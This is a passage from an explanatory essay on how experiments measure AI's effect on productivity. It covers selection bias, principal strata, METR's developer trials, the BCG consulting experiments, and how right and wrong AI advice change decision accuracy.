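Coppock (2019) discusses an experiment in which White and colleagues emailed election officials a question about voter identification, signing some emails with Latino names and others with non-Latino white names. Officials replied to 70.5 per cent of the emails with white names and 64.8 per cent of those with Latino names. Both rates cover every email, so the comparison is sound. White and colleagues then compared how friendly the replies were, which left out everyone who hadn't replied. Officials who would answer only a white name are therefore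 represented only among the replies to white names, and they may write differently from officials who answer everybody. Comparing only finished reports, or only code that passed review, has the same flaw.

The usual remedy is to record the category before the draw. For emails, this only requires an expert to label them. It is harder when the category depends on the worker's own opinion, because asking for it may change how the worker behaves. *Priming bias versus post-treatment bias in experimental designs* (Blackwell, Brown and colleagues, 2025) analyses the trade-off between asking before the draw and asking after it. For example, a programmer who has just written down that AI will halve the time for a task may rely on it more than usual. Collecting such forecasts well before the work starts should weaken this effect, though it may not remove it.

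### Sorting by what would have happened either way

Sometimes the researcher does want to know about caught emails in particular, for example whether AI slows analysts down on attacks they would have caught anyway. In 2002, Constantine Frangakis and Donald Rubin proposed a proper way to ask this. Just as each email has two potential handling times, it has two potential decisions, one the analyst would make with AI and one the analyst would make without it. Frangakis and Rubin group cases by this pair of decisions and call the groups *principal strata*.

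| Principal stratum | Decision with AI | Decision without AI | Emails in the example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always caught | Caught | Caught | 8 easy |
| Caught only with AI | Caught | Missed | 2 hard |
| Caught only without AI | Missed | Caught | None |
| Never caught | Missed | Missed | None |

Random assignment determines which of the two decisions happens, but it can't change what either decision would be. A comparison within a stratum is therefore as fair as one within a ground-truth category. In the example, the always-caught emails take 2 minutes with AI and 2 minutes without, so the estimated effect is correctly zero.

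Nobody can see which stratum an email is in. When an analyst with AI catches an email, the analyst might or might not have caught it without AI. Researchers often simplify the problem by assuming *monotonicity*, meaning that the treatment never makes anyone's outcome worse. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials*, which covers a trial of remote care for older people, assumes that the care never causes the death of someone who would otherwise have survived. The equivalent assumption for email is that AI never makes an analyst miss an attack.

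With that assumption, every malicious email caught without AI is an always-caught email. The control group caught 80 per cent of its malicious emails and the AI group caught all of them, so eight of the ten caught with AI must be always-caught, but the researchers don't know which eight. If they are the quickest eight, their average is 2 minutes. If they are the slowest eight, it is (6 × 2 + 2 × 8) ÷ 8 = 3.5 minutes. The effect of AI on always-caught emails therefore lies between zero and an extra 1.5 minutes, which is too wide a range to be of much use to a manager.

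Monotonicity is also a doubtful assumption for AI advice. When analysts in the phishing trial could see the AI's verdict, they missed far more of the malicious emails it had wrongly cleared, so some emails must belong to the "caught only without AI" stratum. Dropping the assumption widens the range. Researchers can narrow it with other measured variables, but *Identifying Principal Stratum Causal Effects Conditional on a Post-treatment Intermediate Response* (2021) notes that the extra assumptions behind one such approach are often hard to justify.

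Statisticians disagree about whether the strata are worth using. At the *University of Pennsylvania 11th annual conference on statistical issues in clinical trials*, Eric Tchetgen Tchetgen objected that "you have no idea who those individuals are", referring to people who would catch HIV with or without a vaccine. Devan Mehrotra, whose team had built the main analysis of an HIV vaccine trial around that group, defended the method. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* repeats a related objection by Stensrud and Dukes, that nobody can observe the strata when choosing a treatment.

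The complaint seems right for AI assistance. A security manager can't send the always-caught emails to one queue and the rest to another. Principal strata can help explain why a tool slows people down, but a firm deciding how to use the tool will usually learn more from the time analysts spent on all malicious emails and the share of those emails they caught.

### Access to AI and use of AI

One principal stratum is much easier to study, and Tchetgen Tchetgen made an exception for it. It consists of the cases in which people would take the treatment if offered it. In a trial where the control group has no access to AI, these are the tasks on which a worker would use AI if allowed, and researchers can see how many there are by observing the treatment group. *Intermediate outcomes in randomized clinical trials* traces the method to instrumental variables in econometrics.

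Let *c* be the share of tasks on which workers with access actually use the tool. If access makes no difference to a task unless the worker uses the tool, then

effect of access = *c* × (effect on tasks where workers use it) + (1 − *c*) × 0.

Dividing the effect of access by *c* gives the effect of use.

One example is METR's first developer trial, which found the 19 per cent slowdown. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for an average of five years. The programmers supplied 246 tasks, averaging about two hours each, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The slowdown is now a historical result, because the programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are several generations old.

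Becker and colleagues told the programmers to use any AI tools they liked, or none if they expected none to help. In the screen recordings that the team labelled, programmers used AI on 83.6 per cent of the tasks where it was allowed. Dividing the 19 per cent slowdown by 0.836 gives a slowdown of about 23 per cent on the tasks where they used it. The adjustment is much smaller than at Alibaba because the programmers usually chose to use AI.

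Access to AI can sometimes affect workers even when they don't use it. A programmer who spends ten minutes deciding whether to hand a task to an AI, and then doesn't, has lost that time. The result also applies only to the tasks for which workers chose the tool. Ni and colleagues' estimate for using suggestions in every chat assumes the suggestions would have been just as helpful in the chats where agents ignored them, but agents may have ignored them because they were less helpful.

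*Post-treatment problems* (2025) uses a community policing scheme to distinguish a quantity between the two, the effect of being *offered* a programme on the people who would respond to the offer. This can include effects that don't come through the response itself. For AI, it would be everything that happens to the people who adopt the tool once their employer buys it, including the training and any change in how managers assign work.

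Comparing a single programmer's tasks done with AI to those done without it can still mislead, because the programmer chose when to use AI. If the programmer turns to AI mainly when stuck, even a helpful tool will appear to slow the work down.

### Tasks that never enter the study

Becker and colleagues had programmers list real tasks from their own projects and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. Only then did they randomly assign each task to allow or forbid AI, so AI could not change what was on the list. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which AI can increase by making code wordier or splitting one change into several.

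The forecasts also corrected for chance differences between the tasks assigned to each group. In a plain comparison of average times, tasks took 34 per cent longer with AI. But programmers had expected the tasks assigned to AI to take a little longer anyway, and adjusting for the forecasts reduced the figure to 19 per cent.

None of this solves the problem of programmers leaving tasks off the list. Becker and colleagues asked for tasks of no more than two hours, or longer ones broken into pieces, and studied only programming. They also recognised that people who rely heavily on AI might be less willing to take part, since they would have to do about half their work without it. This was a minor concern in 2025, but within months it had undermined the follow-up study.

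*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports on the follow-up experiment, which covered 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks. It estimated that AI cut task time by 18 per cent for the returning programmers and 4 per cent for the newcomers. These estimates are probably too low, because 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers held back some tasks. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR describes the data as "only very weak evidence" of how much the speed-up has grown since early 2025.

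A small example shows how withholding distorts an average. Suppose AI saves 10 per cent of the time on half of a programmer's tasks and 40 per cent on the other half, so the true average saving is 25 per cent. The programmer submits every task of the first sort but withholds 60 per cent of the tasks on which AI helps most. Out of 100 tasks, the study receives 50 that save 10 per cent and 20 that save 40 per cent, and reports

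(50 × 10 + 20 × 40) ÷ 70 = 18.6 per cent.

Even with a flawless draw, the overall answer can be too low, although the two category effects are still correct. If the researchers could tell the two sorts of task apart, and knew that they were equally common in the programmer's real work, they could reweight the results to recover the 25 per cent. This fails if a programmer withholds *every* task of one sort, as the programmer with the 20-hour tasks roughly described doing, because the study then has no data on that sort.

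A large effect is hard to hide by withholding tasks. Suppose, as in the example, that 30 per cent of the newcomers' tasks were missing. If the true saving were 25 per cent, the missing tasks would need an average saving of (25 − 0.7 × 4) ÷ 0.3 = 74 per cent for the measured saving to be only 4 per cent. AI clearly does save that much on some tasks, but it is a high average for nearly a third of someone's work.

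TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, looked for signs of this pattern in the data that METR released. TFD estimated that AI made tasks 6 per cent faster across the whole sample. The estimated speed-up was 12 per cent on tasks where programmers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5 per cent on the rest. Programmers made these forecasts before the draw, so this is a legitimate way to sort tasks, and the difference is in the direction expected under METR's explanation.

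But the evidence is weak. TFD reports no standard errors, and since METR's interval for the newcomers is 24 percentage points wide, a gap of 7 points between two parts of the sample could easily be due to chance. TFD chose the one-hour threshold after trying others and finding that higher thresholds gave bigger differences, and choosing a threshold this way tends to exaggerate the gap. The threshold also mixes up task length with suitability for AI, because AI can save an hour only on a task that takes more than an hour.

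TFD then roughly adjusts for the missing tasks and estimates a speed-up of 20 per cent. The calculation assumes that half of all tasks or programmers are missing, whereas METR's 30 to 50 per cent is the share of programmers who withheld *some* tasks. It also gives half the weight to figures based on the single programmer with the largest estimated speed-up, 25 per cent. The other half goes to figures based on the whole sample, which come to only 9 or 10 per cent. TFD states that its assumptions were chosen to favour a high number and does not offer 20 per cent as a best guess.

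Programmers' own estimates can't fill the gap. In the first trial, they believed afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, but they had taken 19 per cent longer with it. In METR's early 2026 survey of 349 technical workers, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to do so.

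### Which tasks the average should cover

Even if researchers could list every task, they would have to decide whether to list the tasks of people who have AI or of people who don't. People choose their work partly by how long it takes, which AI changes. The programmer with the 20-hour tasks might never have attempted them before AI existed.

A May 2026 note by METR shows how much this matters with the example of a programmer who works eight hours a day. Before AI, the programmer writes four documents and four pieces of code, each taking an hour. AI halves the time for code but doesn't change the time for documents. The programmer still spends half the day on each type of task, so they now produce four documents and eight pieces of code.

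| Tasks compared | Hours without AI | Hours with AI | Time saved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old tasks: 4 documents, 4 pieces of code | 8 | 6 | 25% |
| New tasks: 4 documents, 8 pieces of code | 12 | 8 | 33% |

The effects on documents and on code are the same in both rows, and only the sample differs. The gap between the rows widens as AI improves. In METR's version of the example, if a piece of code used to take five hours and now takes one, AI saves 40 per cent of the time on the old tasks and 67 per cent on the new ones. Both percentages are correct, but the larger one includes time saved on work that the programmer would not have done without AI.

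METR thinks the tasks in its two trials fall somewhere between these lists. The programmers chose them knowing that AI existed but that they might have to work without it. The trials' averages would therefore be hard to interpret even if no tasks had been withheld, because the tasks represent neither the work people did before AI nor the work they do now.

Records of AI use lead to the opposite error, because they contain only the tasks that people thought worth giving to an AI. METR's note discusses an estimate by Tamkin and McCrory (2025) that the chatbot Claude raises productivity by about 17 per cent overall. They reach it by applying an 80 per cent time saving in conversations with Claude to whole categories of occupational task. A translator may well save 80 per cent on a paragraph pasted into a chatbot, but the same category includes legal documents and scientific works, many of which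 the translator may handle without the chatbot.

METR has considered several ways to fix its experiments. Programmers might accept the tasks they now avoid if METR paid them more and ran shorter, more intensive trials. Assigning each programmer to work with AI on everything or on nothing would remove the incentive to withhold particular tasks, but it would make people even more reluctant to join the group without AI, and it would need more participants to detect the same effect. The researchers could also set the task themselves.

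METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) reports a pilot in which every participant had eight hours of active working time to speed up the same script. The script fine-tuned an AI model, which means giving an existing model further training. Each participant was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

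Participants couldn't withhold tasks, and none had to work without AI, which probably made recruitment easier. But the 1.8 figure compares a newer model with an older one, and because no group worked unaided, it can't be converted into a saving over work without AI. It also comes from a single task, which the researchers picked. Code that a computer can time is unusually easy to improve by trial and error, so the better model's advantage may be smaller on work whose quality is harder to check.

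## Why AI helps more with some tasks than with others

With most work, unlike the script in METR's pilot, a person has to read what the AI produced and decide whether it is good enough. On some tasks, this takes almost as long as doing the work by hand.

A simple formula shows what follows from this. Suppose a task takes *m* minutes by hand. A worker who uses AI first spends *c* minutes writing the request and checking the output. With probability *a* the output is good enough and the worker moves on. Otherwise the worker discards it and does the task by hand, which takes another *m* minutes. The average time with AI is therefore

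*c* + (1 − *a*) × *m*,

and the saving, as a share of the time by hand, is

*a* − *c*/*m*.

AI saves time only if its success rate, *a*, is higher than *c*/*m*, the time spent prompting and checking as a fraction of the time the work takes by hand. Here are three invented cases, with times in minutes:

| Task | By hand (*m*) | Prompt and check (*c*) | Success rate (*a*) | Average time with AI | Result |
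| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long report | 60 | 15 | 0.8 | 15 + 0.2 × 60 = 27 | 55% saved |
| Short reply, better AI | 10 | 8 | 0.9 | 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 9 | 10% saved |
| Short reply, worse AI | 10 | 8 | 0.7 | 8 + 0.3 × 10 = 11 | 10% lost |

Prompting the AI and checking its output take a quarter of the time needed to write the report by hand, but four-fifths of the time needed to write the reply. The AI therefore saves far more time on the report, even though it fails there twice as often as the better AI does on the reply. Even an AI that never failed could save only 20 per cent of the time on the reply.

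Tasks that are slow to do and quick to check, such as writing a program that has to pass an existing set of tests, have a low *c*/*m*. Summarising a contract has a higher *c*/*m*, because the only sure way to find out whether the summary omits an important clause is to read the contract. The phishing trial was also unpromising in this respect, because analysts without AI took about 2.3 minutes per email, and checking the AI's verdict still requires looking at the email.

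The time AI saves depends on the worker as well as the task. Suppose a novice needs 60 minutes for the report without AI and an expert needs 20, and both take 15 minutes to prompt and check. With a success rate of 0.8, the novice saves 55 per cent of the time and the expert 5 per cent. But an expert who can prompt and check in 5 minutes also saves 55 per cent. Skill lowers both the time needed without AI (*m*) and the time spent prompting and checking (*c*), so we can't tell from the arithmetic alone whether novices or experts gain more.

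### What the formula leaves out

The formula holds only if the worker notices every failure. If the worker notices only a share *d* of them, the average time with AI is *c* + (1 − *a*) × *d* × *m*, and a share (1 − *a*) × (1 − *d*) of the finished work is wrong. In the last row of the table, a worker who notices half the failures takes 9.5 minutes instead of 11, which turns the 10 per cent loss into a 5 per cent saving, but 15 per cent of the replies are wrong. In a study that measured only time, this worker would appear more productive than one who noticed every failure.

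Discarding the output is also the worst case, since a flawed draft may take only a few minutes to repair. The formula describes someone who uses AI on every task, but a worker who knew *a* and *c*/*m* in advance would use it only where it saved time. When AI slows down people who are free to ignore it, as it did in METR's first trial, they have probably misjudged where it helps.

The formula also leaves out the quality of successful work, which may be better or worse than what the worker would have produced alone. The University of Ulm's *GenAI in knowledge work* describes a study in which employees researched information, summarised content and came up with new ideas, some with a generative AI application and a control group without it. Mathias Klier led the study with a digital subsidiary of the machinery maker Liebherr. AI sped up many of the tasks, but its effect on quality depended on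 the type of task. The employees who performed worst without AI gained most.

*The Value of GenAI in Knowledge Work*, an account from KIT, a partner university, adds that the employees with AI produced more uniform work. Bottesch (2025), in *Towards Generative Monoculture?*, measured this in a field experiment with 99 knowledge workers at a multinational industrial company. With AI, their work became more alike in style and content, whether they were gathering knowledge, packaging it for others or creating something new. If fifty employees submit the same good idea, the company has only one idea, but a grader who scored each submission separately would report a large gain.

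The model also leaves out learning. A worker who practises a task gets faster at it, so *m* falls over time, and relying on AI might speed up this learning or prevent it.

### Tasks that the AI could and could not do

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports one of the best-known experiments on how the effect of AI differs between tasks. The experiment involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group and is now mainly of historical interest, because it tested OpenAI's GPT-4 as it stood in April 2023. Of two tasks that look equally hard to a person, an AI may find one easy and be unable to do the other. The researchers call the uneven boundary between the tasks AI can and can't do the "jagged technological frontier".

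About half the consultants (385) did 18 tasks about launching a new shoe, such as proposing ideas, dividing the market into segments and drafting a press release. Pretests had shown that GPT-4 could produce good answers to such tasks from simple prompts. The other 373 did one task that the researchers had designed so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. They had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but the notes contained details that changed the answer, and GPT-4 drew the wrong conclusion.

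Within each half, a random draw gave consultants no AI, GPT-4, or GPT-4 with a short training in how to write prompts.

| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shoe tasks** | | | |
| Quality of answers (1–10) | 4.4 | 5.7 | 5.9 |
| Minutes to reach the last task | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand task** | | | |
| Correct recommendations | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes taken | 38 | 31 | 26 |
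| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

GPT-4 raised quality on the shoe tasks by about a third but cut the share of correct brand recommendations by an average of 19 percentage points. It saved a similar share of the time on both, 23 to 28 per cent on the shoe tasks and 18 to 30 per cent on the brand task, so someone who measured only time would have missed the difference.

Measuring correct answers per hour would not have revealed the problem either. Dividing the average time by the share of correct answers gives about 45 minutes per correct recommendation without AI and 44 with it. But wrong recommendations rose from 16 per cent of the total to 29 per cent with GPT-4 alone and 40 per cent with GPT-4 and training, and a company that acts on a wrong recommendation may lose far more than the consultant's time.

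If the consultants had noticed the AI's mistakes and started again, they would have taken longer than the control group. Many evidently accepted the wrong answer, like the careless worker above. Some of the time saved may instead have come from GPT-4 quickly writing the persuasive argument that the task also required.

GPT-4 also made bad advice harder to recognise. Graders who did not know the correct brand gave consultants with AI higher marks for clarity, persuasiveness and coherence, whether their recommendations were right or wrong. The exact size of the difference within each group is unreliable, because the AI also affected which consultants chose the right brand. A manager who used to recognise a weak analysis by its muddled writing can no longer rely on that clue, so checking takes more effort for everyone who reads the work later.

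The researchers chose a task that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment does not show how common such tasks were in consulting, even in 2023. The shoe tasks also differed from the brand task in having no single right answer, so part of the difference in results could come from the type of task or how the researchers scored it, rather than from the AI's success rate.

*Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) found a similar split, though it compared only two tasks. Neither was designed around a single trick question to make the AI fail. On the task involving documents, workers with AI scored 17 per cent higher and finished 34 per cent faster. On the task involving data, they scored 12 per cent lower and saved no significant amount of time.

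Broad labels such as "data analysis" are a poor guide to where AI will help. *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026), which surveyed workers, found that the largest time saving among 156 tasks was for problem-solving and data analysis, at 11.8 per cent. Workers saved time on 140 of the tasks and took longer on 10, mainly those involving physical coordination or customer complaints. Workers' own estimates can be badly wrong, as METR's first trial showed. But even if these are right, AI can save time on data analysis on average and still cause a loss on a particular data task, as in the public-sector experiment.

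### What the worker could do without AI

A second experiment at BCG also used GPT-4 on tasks it could not solve alone, and in this one the AI helped. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave consultants 90-minute problems in coding, statistics and prediction that the firm would normally give to a data scientist. Most had no coding experience. The researchers randomly gave some consultants ChatGPT and a short training in using it, and gave the control group training in Stack Overflow (a question-and-answer site for programmers) and similar public resources. On a scale set by the work of BCG's own data scientists, the consultants with ChatGPT scored 49 points higher than the control group in coding, 20 in statistics and 17 in prediction.

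The most likely reason for the opposite results is how well the consultants could do each task without AI. In the brand task, 84 per cent of them were right on their own, so accepting the AI's answer could hardly improve their results and often replaced a correct recommendation with a wrong one. Few of the consultants in the data-science experiment could have done well alone, so even partly correct help improved their work. The way GPT-4 failed may also matter. It could do and explain much of the data-science work but needed a person to steer it between steps, whereas in the brand task it gave a complete, plausible and wrong answer.

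Even with ChatGPT, the consultants as a group fell short of the data scientists' standard, and only those who already had some coding skill matched it, in coding and statistics. They also learned little. When they later answered technical questions without ChatGPT, they did no better than the control group, and they were worse at guessing which problems ChatGPT could solve. People who misjudge what AI can do will use it on the wrong tasks.

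The customer-support study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues shows the worker's ability and the AI's success rate pulling in different directions. It is also a historical result, since the assistant ran on a GPT-3 model. It gained most on moderately rare problems, and the formula suggests why. The numbers below are invented:

| Type of problem | By hand (*m*) | Prompt and check (*c*) | Success rate (*a*) | Time saved |
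| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Common | 20 | 10 | 0.9 | 40% |
| Moderately rare | 40 | 10 | 0.8 | 55% |
| Very rare | 60 | 10 | 0.4 | 23% |

Live-chat agents solve common problems quickly because they have seen them before, so AI can save them little time. Very rare problems take longer to solve, but the AI often fails on them because it has learned from few examples. This explanation fits only loosely, because the assistant suggested replies during a live chat and agents did not start again when a suggestion was bad.

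The same company's data are also better than Alibaba's for comparing workers, because it assigned chats to agents at random, so strong and weak agents faced a similar mix of problems. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant performed as well as agents with more than six months' experience who didn't. The assistant had learned from the company's past conversations, including those of its best agents, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that it passed on those agents' methods. If so, the best agents would gain little, because the assistant would mostly suggest what they already do.

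AI does not always help weaker workers most. HIIG's *talent management in the age of generative ai* describes a field experiment by Jia and colleagues at a telemarketing firm, where the more skilled staff gained most because AI support let them answer customers' questions more creatively and sell more. To reconcile the conflicting results, *Verified, not generated* (2026) proposes that AI narrows the gap between workers when its output is reliable or carries expertise that the weaker ones lack, and does harm when users have to judge for themselves which of its suggestions to accept. In one study it cites, Kenyan entrepreneurs received open-ended business advice from an AI and had to decide what to act on. Those who had been doing badly tended to do worse when they followed the advice.

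In the formula, weak workers have a high *m*, which favours them, but they may also take longer to check the output or miss more of its errors. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) found evidence that checking can matter more than knowledge. They randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with either a language model or traditional materials. The model raised average performance, but the gains depended on how well participants could question the model, filter its output and verify it, rather than on their grades or prior knowledge. Those who were bad at this gained little or did worse.

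AI may also help people less as the work gets further from their own field. *The GenAI Wall Effect* (Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 78 workers at IG Group, a trading company. According to *Gen AI Boosts Productivity, But Can't Turn Novices Into Experts* (Rand, 2026), AI helped marketing specialists and software developers take on work outside their usual roles, but it helped them more with planning articles than with writing them. A plan is short and fairly easy for a non-specialist to judge, which would fit the formula, though the experiment did not measure how much effort checking took.

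### Tasks that workers would otherwise not attempt

The formula does not apply to tasks that a worker cannot do at all, because *m* is then infinite. AI may matter most for these tasks, but most measurements of time also leave them out, since an unfinished task has no completion time.

*Task Expansion with Generative AI*, by Brosch, Langer and colleagues, reports a trial in which 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools did tasks within and beyond their training. Germany sets the curriculum nationally, so the researchers could separate work that apprentices are trained to do from work that they are not. After all apprentices completed the same baseline task without AI, each did one task from the curriculum and two beyond it, which resembled the work of a software engineer or an IT infrastructure architect. These three tasks came in random order and lasted 20 minutes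 each. The treatment group used ChatGPT with GPT-4o and GPT-5. The trial was preregistered in the AEA RCT Registry as *New Technologies and Productivity* (2025).

With AI, apprentices' scores, as a share of the available points, rose by 26 to 44 percentage points, roughly doubling. The gain was 26 to 31 points on the two tasks beyond the curriculum. Gains tended to be larger where apprentices scored lower without AI, but the largest gain was on the curriculum task. Both can be true if the curriculum is an imperfect guide to difficulty, or if the tendency is weak.

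A pattern like this arises partly from the scoring scale. If AI brought everyone to about 70 points on every task, apprentices would gain 50 points on tasks where they score 20 unaided and 20 points on tasks where they score 50. The gains also depend on what the control group had, which was a computer without internet access. Apprentices take their exams under those conditions, but at work they could search the web. Wiles and colleagues made a more realistic comparison by giving their control group the usual online resources.

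Some of the gain came from apprentices attempting tasks they would otherwise have left blank. AI raised the chance of submitting a substantive answer most on the task that apprentices in each specialisation found hardest without it. An invented example shows how this feeds into the average. Suppose 60 per cent of apprentices submit an answer without AI and score an average of 50, and 90 per cent submit with AI and score an average of 70. If a blank counts as zero, the averages for everyone are

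without AI: 0.6 × 50 = 30,

with AI: 0.9 × 70 = 63.

Of the 33 points gained, 15 come from extra answers if these are valued at the old standard (0.3 × 50), and 18 come from better answers (0.9 × 20). If the extra answers are valued at the new standard, they account for 21 points and better answers for 12. Both splits are equally correct, so a study should report the submission rate and the average for everyone instead of a single split.

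Among apprentices who submitted something, those with AI also scored higher. But having AI affected who submitted, so this comparison has the problem described in the previous section. The extra submissions probably came from weaker apprentices, which would lower the AI group's average. If so, the comparison understates how much AI improved the work of apprentices who would have submitted anyway. The same problem affects the data-science experiment, in which 487 of the 986 consultants counted in the paper's introduction submitted work.

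After each task, apprentices answered four questions unaided to test their understanding. Those who had used AI understood the tasks at least as well as those who had not, and did better on several. The questions tested understanding only minutes after the task, and other studies that Brosch and colleagues discuss reached different conclusions over longer periods. High-school students who practised with an unrestricted AI tutor did worse in later mathematics exams taken without it, while the customer-support agents kept their productivity gains when the assistant went down. In a three-month experiment with patent lawyers, AI helped junior lawyers most while they were using it, but only senior lawyers performed better afterwards without it.

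### What newer models change

Newer models have a higher success rate on most tasks, so an old experiment's list of tasks that AI can't do is the first part of it to go out of date. GPT-4's errors on the brand task in 2023 don't show what a current model would get wrong. In the formula, raising *a* from 0.7 to 0.95 turns the 10 per cent loss on the short reply into a 15 per cent saving.

Further gains on that task would have to come from a lower *c*. Better models can lower *c* somewhat, for example by needing fewer instructions. They also make it worthwhile to hand over much longer tasks, for which prompting and checking take a smaller share of the time. The tasks that the programmer in METR's follow-up described as taking 2 hours with AI and 20 without had a *c*/*m* of at most 0.1.

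When AI succeeds more often, its failures also take longer to find. If a worker spends 15 minutes checking each output and one output in five is bad, finding a failure takes an average of 75 minutes. If one in fifty is bad, it takes 12.5 hours. Many workers will stop checking long before that. Whether they should depends on how much damage a single undetected error can do.

The experiments can't show how fast this change is happening, because newer ones differ from older ones in their workers, tasks and control groups as well as in the AI. For example, the apprentices' gains with GPT-5 aren't directly comparable to the consultants' losses with GPT-4. METR's pilot is better designed for measuring progress because it gave people the same task with either an older or a newer model.

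### Telling the explanations apart

The AI's success rate, the effort of checking its work, the worker's unaided skill and the decision to attempt a task can each produce the same pattern of large gains on some tasks and small gains on others. To separate these causes, a study has to change or measure them one at a time.

Researchers can measure the AI's success rate by running it alone on every task before the experiment. The researchers in both BCG experiments did something close to this when choosing their tasks, so we can attribute the consultants' wrong recommendations to the AI's failure with some confidence. Neither experiment included a range of otherwise similar tasks with different success rates, so neither shows how quickly the benefit falls as the AI gets worse. Bono planted errors in the phishing trial, which varied whether the advice was right without changing the email.

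Unaided skill is easy to measure by giving everyone a baseline task before the treatment group gets the AI, as both Brosch and colleagues and Dell'Acqua and colleagues did. Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that consultants who scored in the lower half at baseline gained most on the shoe tasks. But their supporting chart compares consultants' scores with AI to their own earlier scores. Some people score in the lower half because they had a bad day, and they would have improved on the next task without help. The sound comparison is between consultants with and without AI who scored in the same half at baseline.

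Brosch and colleagues found that apprentices' gains from AI did not differ consistently with their earlier schooling. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026), an experiment with 1,174 adults on a self-contained business problem, found that AI narrowed but did not close the gap between more and less educated people. Earlier schooling may have mattered less for apprentices because they all have similar training. Apprentices whose self-rated skill in using AI was above the median gained more, which could reflect better prompts, quicker checking or more confidence in the output.

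Those possibilities are hard to separate because almost nobody directly measures how much work it takes to check AI output. Total time on a task includes prompting, reading, correcting and starting again. Brosch and colleagues recorded browser histories, timestamps and conversations with ChatGPT, which could be used to break down this total. An experiment could also vary only how hard an AI answer is to check, for example by giving everyone the same one but showing only half of them where in the source documents each claim came from.

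## Decisions made with correct and incorrect AI advice

Someone who uses AI to draft a report can keep the good paragraphs and rewrite the bad ones, but a yes/no judgement has to be accepted or rejected as a whole, and checking it usually means doing the whole task. A wrong judgement can be a false alarm or a miss, and the two usually have very different consequences. When workers start using the tool, they don't know which cases it will get right or which kind of error it will make on the others.

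Let *q* be the share of cases in which the AI is right. Let *G* be the number of percentage points by which right advice raises the worker's chance of deciding correctly, and *H* the number by which wrong advice lowers it. Then

net effect on accuracy = *q* × *G* − (1 − *q*) × *H*.

Suppose a worker is right 90 per cent of the time alone, 95 per cent with right advice and 60 per cent with wrong advice. The gain from right advice, *G*, is 5 points, and the harm from wrong advice, *H*, is 30. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time adds 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 30 = 1.5 points, and one that is right 80 per cent of the time subtracts 2. The break-even accuracy is *H* ÷ (*G* + *H*), or about 86 per cent. A worker this competent needs a very accurate AI because right advice can add at most ten points, while wrong advice could subtract up to ninety. On malicious emails in the phishing trial, *G* was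 about 6 points and *H* about 29, so an AI that was wrong about one in five of them brought no benefit.

### A more accurate AI can make people miss more

The formula applies separately to each task category, and an AI can improve on average while getting worse in the category that matters most. In a hypothetical set of 10,000 scans, 500 show a tumour. Without AI, radiologists catch 80 per cent of the tumours and correctly clear 90 per cent of the healthy patients. On scans with tumours, correct AI advice raises their accuracy by 10 percentage points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. On healthy scans, correct advice raises it by 5 points and wrong advice lowers it by 15.

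| | No AI | Older AI | Newer AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI right on tumours | – | 80% | 60% |
| AI right on healthy scans | – | 80% | 98% |
| AI right overall | – | 80% | 96% |
| Tumours the radiologists catch | 400 | 410 | 370 |
| Healthy patients they wrongly flag | 950 | 855 | 513 |
| Correct decisions | 8,950 | 9,055 | 9,357 |

The newer AI is far more accurate than the older one, and radiologists who use it make the most correct decisions. However, they miss 30 more tumours than they would alone. The AI's advice is correct for 60% of tumours, which raises the radiologists' detection rate on those by 10 points, and incorrect for the other 40%, which lowers it by 30 points. The net change is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6 points. With the AI, 437 healthy patients also avoid a false alarm, so it does more harm than good if one missed tumour is worse than about 15 false alarms.

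Real systems can be just as lopsided, though not always in this direction. *SIR-Bench* (Begimher, Leo and colleagues at Amazon Web Services, 2026) tests AI agents that investigate security alerts by replaying attacks and harmless activity in cloud environments set up for the purpose. The team's own agent recognised 97.1 per cent of 475 real incidents but correctly dismissed only 73.4 per cent of 319 false alarms, so it was right on about 88 per cent of the test cases. If only one alert in twenty were real, the same agent would be right about 75 per cent of the time, and about five in six of the alerts it flagged would be false alarms. A buyer therefore needs to know both rates and the share of alerts that are real, because overall accuracy depends on all three.

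### Why good advice did not help radiologists on average

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, tested 227 professional radiologists on chest X-rays from 324 past patients. They randomly varied whether the radiologists saw an AI's estimated probability for each finding and whether they saw the patient's clinical history. Most chest findings have no definitive test, so the researchers scored answers against the pooled opinion of five specialists. By that standard, the AI, an academic program from 2019, was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists.

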